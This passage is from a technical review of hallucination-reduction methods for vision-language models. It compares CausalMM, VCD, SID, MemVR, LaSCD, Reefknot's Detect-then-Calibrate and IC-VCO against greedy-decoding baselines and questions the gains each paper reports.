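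CausalMM's decoding rule may be a simpler reason for its similarity to greedy decoding. The rule multiplies the normal logits by 1 + 2γ before subtracting the scrambled ones. If the scrambled runs give "Yes" and "No" equal logits, the gap between the two normal logits triples at γ = 1, and an answer's probability rises from 70% to 93%. Direct sampling would then nearly always pick the model's favourite answer, even without the cut-off. Real scrambled runs probably favour one answer to some extent, but much of the gain over direct sampling could come from this effect.

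Yin and colleagues' objection applies to CausalMM because, like the methods they tested, it uses a subtraction, a plausibility constraint and a baseline of direct sampling. But they didn't measure CausalMM's effect, so none of this shows that it fails. CausalMM run under greedy decoding might still improve on greedy decoding alone, but Zhou and colleagues report no such test. Some later work uses this stricter baseline. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (2026), for example, proposes another causal method and uses greedy decoding by default.

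### Whether the contrast responds to hallucination

A method could match greedy decoding on average and still correct the answers that need correcting. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for such a correction inside the model. They studied VCD, ICD and SID but, like Yin and his co-authors, neither tested nor cited CausalMM.

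They took the MSCOCO questions to which LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" and separated about 260 hallucinations from 3,453 correct answers. For each question they measured how far the contrast moved the model towards "yes" or "no". A useful contrast should push the hallucinations towards "no" and leave the correct answers alone. VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinations further towards "yes".

They measured how well the contrast separates the two groups by calculating the probability that it pushes a randomly chosen hallucination further from "yes" than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 means it doesn't separate them. VCD scored 0.52, ICD 0.64 and SID 0.69. An artificial correction that they designed to target hallucinations scored about 0.89, so the test can detect a correction that does this.

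Bendre and colleagues' conclusion that the contrast is unrelated to hallucination holds for VCD but goes too far for SID. SID moved both groups towards "yes", by an average of 1.61 logits for hallucinations and 3.11 for correct answers, which is a real difference in the right direction. Its accuracy was also 0.4 points higher than greedy decoding's, while VCD and ICD were 0.4 points lower.

A further control weakens even SID's result. Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with one fixed number, added to the "Yes" side of every question. The best number gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.89% for SID. They chose it on the same questions they scored, which favours it slightly, but a single number can't overfit much to 9,000 questions. Because the number doesn't depend on the image, an improvement it can reproduce is poor evidence that a method helps the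 model use the image better.

How CausalMM would do on these tests is unknown. Its scrambled runs differ from runs on a noised picture, and in one example the difference may have mattered. Both Zhou and colleagues and Yin and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 how many uncut fruits were in an image. The model wrongly answered four. VCD left the answer unchanged, while CausalMM changed it to three. But this is only one question, and direct sampling can change an answer by chance.

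### Captions and newer models

POPE answers are a single word, so Bendre and colleagues also tested captions from LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. The table shows the percentage of captions with at least one invented object.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Plausibility constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
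| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best on every model. On the two newer models, adding a contrast to the constraint made the captions worse. On LLaVA-1.5, replacing VCD's contrast with random noise of similar size reduced the rate from 57.2% to 51.4%, so the values VCD computes did more harm than noise. The same replacement made almost no difference for SID.

In the tests that accompanied Owl, however, fewer of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained invented objects with CausalMM than with greedy decoding. This is the best independent evidence for CausalMM because greedy decoding is the stricter baseline, but shorter captions may explain some of the improvement.

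Newer models reach higher POPE scores without any of these methods. In *SAVAA* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 93.24% in the random setting and 88.48% in the popular setting, well above LLaVA-1.5 with CausalMM. None of the four hallucination-reducing methods in that comparison improved Qwen3-VL's accuracy in the random setting. On InternVL3.5-8B, the best of them added 1.4 points.

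## The group's other work on hallucination

POPE and CHAIR count invented objects, but a model can name the right objects and still get the relation between them wrong. Hu's group built Reefknot, a benchmark for such errors. The group has published two more training-free methods, MemVR and LaSCD, and a training method, IC-VCO. Hu is the last and corresponding author of the Reefknot and MemVR papers. He shares the corresponding role with Hui Xiong on LaSCD and with Haolin Deng on IC-VCO.

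### Reefknot: errors about relations

In *Reefknot*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) extracted triplets such as "boy, eating, food" from Visual Genome, a dataset of photographs annotated with objects and their relations. They used ChatGPT to sort the relations into perceptive ones, which are positions such as "on" or "behind", and cognitive ones, which are actions or states such as "eating" or "watching". Four experts reviewed every question at least three times and removed those that could be answered without the picture, such as whether a window is on a wall.

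The benchmark has 21,880 questions about 11,084 images, in yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended form. The paper's counts for the three forms add up to only 21,560. The researchers tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o did best overall, but it got 40.93% of the multiple-choice questions about perceptive relations wrong, compared with 11.53% of those about cognitive relations.

Zheng and colleagues present this gap as their main finding and put it at ten points across all models and settings, but their table doesn't support that. The gap is large in multiple choice and smaller in yes/no questions, and on open-ended questions six of the 12 models did worse on cognitive relations. They suggest the gap arises because training captions describe actions but leave out obvious positions. The answer options could also produce it, because the wrong ones are random. Common sense can rule out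 most random actions for a boy and a pizza, but "on", "near" and "beside" might all fit a cup and a table.

The proposed fix, Detect-then-Calibrate, relies on the model's confidence in its answers. LLaVA's wrong answers on Reefknot had an average probability of 67%, whereas correct factual answers can reach 95%. The method measures the entropy of the probabilities over the possible answers, which is low when one answer dominates and high when the probabilities are close, and intervenes only when entropy exceeds 0.9. If the logarithm is to base 2, a yes/no answer exceeds this threshold when the split is closer than about 68 to 32.

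Above the threshold, the method picks the token with the highest value of

log[(1 + α) × probability at the final layer / (α × probability two layers earlier)]

In the printed formula, α has no effect because it adds the same amount to every token's score. The direction of the contrast is also puzzling. Zheng and colleagues argue that the error arises in the last layers and that earlier layers are more reliable, but dividing by the earlier-layer probability favours tokens that the last layers made more likely.

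On LLaVA-13B, the fix reduced the error rate from 37.06% to 34.50% on Reefknot. On two other benchmarks for relations, it reduced the rate from 29.52% to 22.02% (R-Bench) and from 40.43% to 21.73% (MMRel). The average reduction is 9.6 points (the abstract gives 9.75), and nearly two thirds of it comes from MMRel. VCD did as well on R-Bench, with 22.05%, but slightly increased the error rate on Reefknot and MMRel.

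### MemVR: showing the picture again

MemVR also reacts to uncertainty, but it changes the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. In *Look Twice Before You Answer*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare hallucination to amnesia, arguing that the picture's influence fades in the deeper layers and as the text grows. To counter this, MemVR feeds in the visual tokens a second time.

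They use the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Such a layer compares its input x with a set of stored vectors (keys) and adds up associated vectors (values) in proportion to the match. MemVR does the same with the visual tokens z₁, z₂ and so on, using each token as both key and value:

retrieved = Σᵢ φ(x · zᵢ) × zᵢ

new output = α × retrieved + (1 − α) × normal output

Here x · zᵢ measures how well the hidden state matches a visual token, and φ is the layer's usual activation function. With α at 0.2, the new output is 80% the layer's normal output and 20% information from the visual tokens. Scores on MME improved for α between 0.05 and 0.35 and fell at higher values.

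To determine when to do this, MemVR converts the hidden state at each candidate layer into token probabilities and computes their entropy, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means all tokens are equally likely. When the entropy first exceeds 0.75, it adds the visual tokens in the next layer, at most once per generated token. The trigger may be less selective than it sounds, since Zou and colleagues observe that predictions of even easy words such as "with" become certain only from the middle layers onwards.

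They also offer a proof that the step adds visual information to the hidden state. The proof assumes that the new state keeps everything in the old one, which a weighted average doesn't guarantee.

The paper raises two objections to contrastive decoding. A second run doubles the computation, and noise added to the picture may not bring out the hallucination it is supposed to expose, so the subtraction can introduce new errors. Both objections also apply to CausalMM. MemVR took 1.04 times as long per token as greedy decoding, while VCD took 2.20 times as long and OPERA 3.66 times.

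MemVR raised LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy on MSCOCO from 79.83% to 86.93%. It lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 50.0% to 46.6% without making the captions much shorter. It added 32 points on MME, 28 from the cognition tasks and only 4 from perception, even though a second look should help perception most. The group also used MME to choose which layers to consider, so the MME score partly reflects tuning.

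Zou and colleagues describe two kinds of MemVR failure on MME's questions about celebrities, scenes and landmarks. In the first, the model answered correctly without MemVR, but the extra visual tokens disturbed its reasoning. In the second, the model was wrong with and without MemVR, because the image was complex or the model lacked the necessary knowledge.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), an outside group, trace the disturbance to the background. In *Look Carefully*, they point out that MemVR feeds in every visual token (576 in LLaVA), including those for irrelevant regions. Their own method, AIR, feeds in only selected tokens and image patches. When they limited captions to 64 tokens, MemVR lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contained invented objects only from 22.0% to 21.6%, while AIR lowered it to 18.4%. MemVR did not change this share for Qwen-VL or GLM-4V. Short captions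 are a hard test for a method meant to counter fading, but these results suggest that MemVR does little early in a text.

### LaSCD: how jagged the attention is

In May 2026 the group questioned the idea that models hallucinate because they look too little at the picture. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The model wrongly said yes, and its attention to the image was highest at the very layer that produced the answer. (The Zou here is Xin Zou, the first author of the MemVR paper.)

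They propose looking at the pattern of attention instead of the amount. Image patches form a grid, so the attention weights on them do too. For each patch, the Laplacian adds up the weights of the four neighbours and subtracts four times the patch's own weight. If all four neighbours have weight 0.02, a patch with weight 0.02 gives 0, and a patch with weight 0.10 gives 4 × 0.02 − 4 × 0.10 = −0.32. The method squares these values, adds them up and takes the square root to get the Laplacian energy, which it averages over the attention heads. The energy is higher when attention is jagged than when it is smooth.

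The researchers then took MME questions that models had answered wrongly and checked which answer each layer favoured. The layer with the most attention to the image favoured the right answer in 7.7% of cases, and the layer with the lowest energy did so in 43%. This contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the questions are yes/no and the final answer was always wrong. A layer that picked one of the two words at random would be right half the time, and a layer close to the output, like the one in the cricket example, would nearly always repeat the error.

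Energy also depends on the amount of attention, because doubling every attention weight doubles the energy. The layer that scores as smoothest may therefore be one that hardly attends to the image. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their score mixes smoothness with the amount of attention, and their theoretical argument covers only the case where total attention is fixed.

LaSCD, the resulting method, is a form of contrastive decoding that needs no second run:

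new logit = (1 + α) × final logit − α × logit at the most jagged layer

The method chooses among layers 8 to 29, sets α to 0.1, and considers only tokens that are already plausible under the final layer. An optional term adds the logits of the smoothest layer, multiplied by a constant β and by that layer's highest token probability.

On LLaVA-1.5, LaSCD raised POPE accuracy from 79.83% to 87.16% and lowered the share of captions with invented objects from 50.0% to 40.6%. The caption result uses the optional term, which adds the smoothest layer, with β set to 0.6 for this benchmark. Subtraction alone gave 47.0%, so most of the improvement comes from the added term. Choosing layers by energy seems to help, since choosing them by amount of attention gave 48.0%. But restricting the method to layer 20, which removes the choice of layer, still gave 45.4%, about half of the full improvement.

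The four image models in the tests date from 2023 and 2024. Cao and colleagues say they have not systematically tested much larger models or tasks that need a lot of reasoning. LaSCD also requires access to attention maps and intermediate logits, so it cannot be used with models available only through a commercial interface.

### MemVR and LaSCD against greedy decoding

Greedy decoding is the stated default in both papers, but their POPE baseline of 79.83% matches others' results with direct sampling. In the random setting, their baseline is 83.49%, whereas Yin and colleagues measured 87.1% with greedy decoding. The table compares average accuracy on MSCOCO and includes Bendre and colleagues' control, the fixed push towards "yes".

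| LLaVA-1.5 with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No method, as in the MemVR and LaSCD papers | 79.83 |
| Greedy decoding (Bendre and colleagues) | 85.49 |
| Fixed push towards "yes" (Bendre and colleagues) | 86.86 |
| MemVR, original result | 86.93 |
| MemVR, according to Zhu and colleagues | 85.7 |
| MemVR, according to Cao and colleagues | 85.51 |
| LaSCD | 87.16 |

MemVR's gain falls from seven points to 1.4 when measured against greedy decoding, the same as the fixed push. The gains in the two later papers almost disappear. LaSCD keeps a gain of 1.7 points. These are separate experiments, so differences of a few tenths mean little, but the large gains in both papers come mostly from the choice of baseline.

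A further problem with LaSCD's POPE scores is that, like CausalMM's, they imply a recall that varies widely between settings, from 94% in the random setting to 87% in the popular one and 79% in the adversarial one. MemVR's original scores imply a recall of 79% in all three. Separate tuning can't explain LaSCD's variation if, as Cao and colleagues say, they kept all parameters fixed. LaSCD's scores also imply that it answered "yes" to 53% of questions in the random setting, compared with 39% for greedy decoding in Yin and colleagues' tests, so their criticism of contrastive decoding may well apply here.

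The caption results are more trustworthy because their baseline of 50.0% equals Bendre and colleagues' result for greedy decoding. LaSCD's 40.6% is therefore a substantial improvement on the stricter baseline, even allowing for the specially chosen β. MemVR improves by only 3.4 points in its own paper and 2.4 in Cao and colleagues' rerun.

Cao and colleagues don't list CausalMM among their 12 baseline methods. Their baseline scores for InstructBLIP match those in the CausalMM paper to two decimal places, so an indirect comparison is possible on that model. LaSCD has an average accuracy of 84.87%, compared with 82.65% for CausalMM's combined variant. However, the CausalMM figures are averages over three datasets, and Cao and colleagues don't say which datasets theirs cover.

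### IC-VCO: training on edited pictures

IC-VCO, also from May 2026, changes the model's weights. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′, DPO computes

margin = β × [log(p(y) / p₀(y)) − log(p(y′) / p₀(y′))]

where p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under a frozen copy. Training pushes this margin up. If the model has doubled the probability of the good answer and halved that of the bad one, the margin at β = 0.1 is 0.14. DPO's formula converts this into a 53% chance that the good answer wins.

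Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, argue that ordinary DPO does too little to penalize a model for ignoring the picture. Earlier methods therefore kept the answer fixed and compared a matching picture with a mismatched one. But DPO's derivation contains a term that depends on the input and cancels only if both sides of the comparison have the same input. With two different pictures, this term remains, and the earlier methods ignored it.

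IC-VCO puts both pictures into one input and adds an instruction such as "respond based on the first image". It then trains the model to prefer the answer that fits the first picture over the one that fits the second, given the same input. A second comparison reverses the roles. Because users normally supply one picture, training also includes ordinary DPO on single images. An extra term pulls the single-image preference towards the two-image preference when the two-image preference is correct and more confident.

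The pictures come from an editing pipeline. One model plans a small change to a photograph, such as a different colour or a missing object, and rewrites the answer to match. An image editor makes the change, and the first model checks it. This produced 19,453 pairs. The two pictures in each pair are much more alike than those in an earlier dataset of generated pictures, to keep the model being trained from telling them apart by style or background.

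Deng and colleagues trained two open models with 7 billion parameters and averaged their scores over five benchmarks. All the training in this table used the edited pictures.

| Model and score | Before training | DPO | Best other method | IC-VCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, overall | 59.14 | 60.40 | 62.11 | 63.35 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, overall | 62.46 | 66.08 | 66.34 | 66.82 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, AMBER relations | 74.51 | 76.20 | 79.15 | 70.47 |
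| LLaVA-OneVision, AMBER relations | 75.98 | 80.99 | 81.56 | 73.96 |

The evaluation used greedy decoding, so sampling doesn't inflate these gains. IC-VCO beats DPO by 2.95 points on the first model but by only 0.74 on the second, where most of the improvement comes from DPO with the same pictures.

IC-VCO made both models worse than they were before training on the relation questions in AMBER, a hallucination benchmark. Deng and colleagues note that only 828 of their pairs concern relations. That small number can't be the whole explanation, because DPO improved both models on the same data. Both methods produced gains on CRPE, a second relation test. The group did not use Reefknot, its own benchmark for relation errors.

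How much the two-picture format contributes is also unclear. When Deng and colleagues removed the terms that keep preferred answers from becoming less likely, the first model's overall score fell to 61.15, only 0.75 above DPO. Earlier methods already had such terms. Removing the pull between the two formats lowered the score by just 0.31 points.

### What the methods change and how they explain hallucination

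| Method | What it changes | Cost | Suggested cause of hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalMM | attention in extra runs, then logits | two or three runs per token | priors that distort attention |
| Detect-then-Calibrate | logits, when the model is uncertain | one run and an extra read-out | uncertainty in the last layers |
| MemVR | hidden states | 1.04 times greedy decoding | fading influence of the picture |
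| LaSCD | logits | one run, two extra read-outs and the energy calculation | jagged attention to the picture |
| IC-VCO | weights | image editing and training, then none | training that tolerates ignoring the picture |

IC-VCO needs extra computation only at the start. At 14 seconds per edit, producing the pictures takes roughly 80 hours on one GPU, and training used eight GPUs. The other methods add computation to every token, and they need access to the model's internal workings.

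The group's explanation of hallucination has moved from where a bias comes from to what happens inside the model as it answers. CausalMM attributes hallucination to expectations stored in the model's weights. MemVR also mentions priors, but emphasizes the image's loss of influence during processing, and it lists leaving useful language priors alone as an advantage of its method. LaSCD then disputes that too little attention to the image is the main trigger. IC-VCO returns to language priors, although it appeared in the same month as LaSCD and Xin Zou is the second author of both.

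These accounts are partly compatible. A model may attend to a picture and still base its answer on expectations, as Liang and colleagues found with video. Their views of confidence are harder to reconcile, since Reefknot treats low confidence as the warning sign, while Cao and colleagues present the cricket bat as a confident hallucination. But the model gave its wrong "yes" a probability of only 58%, low enough to trigger Detect-then-Calibrate.
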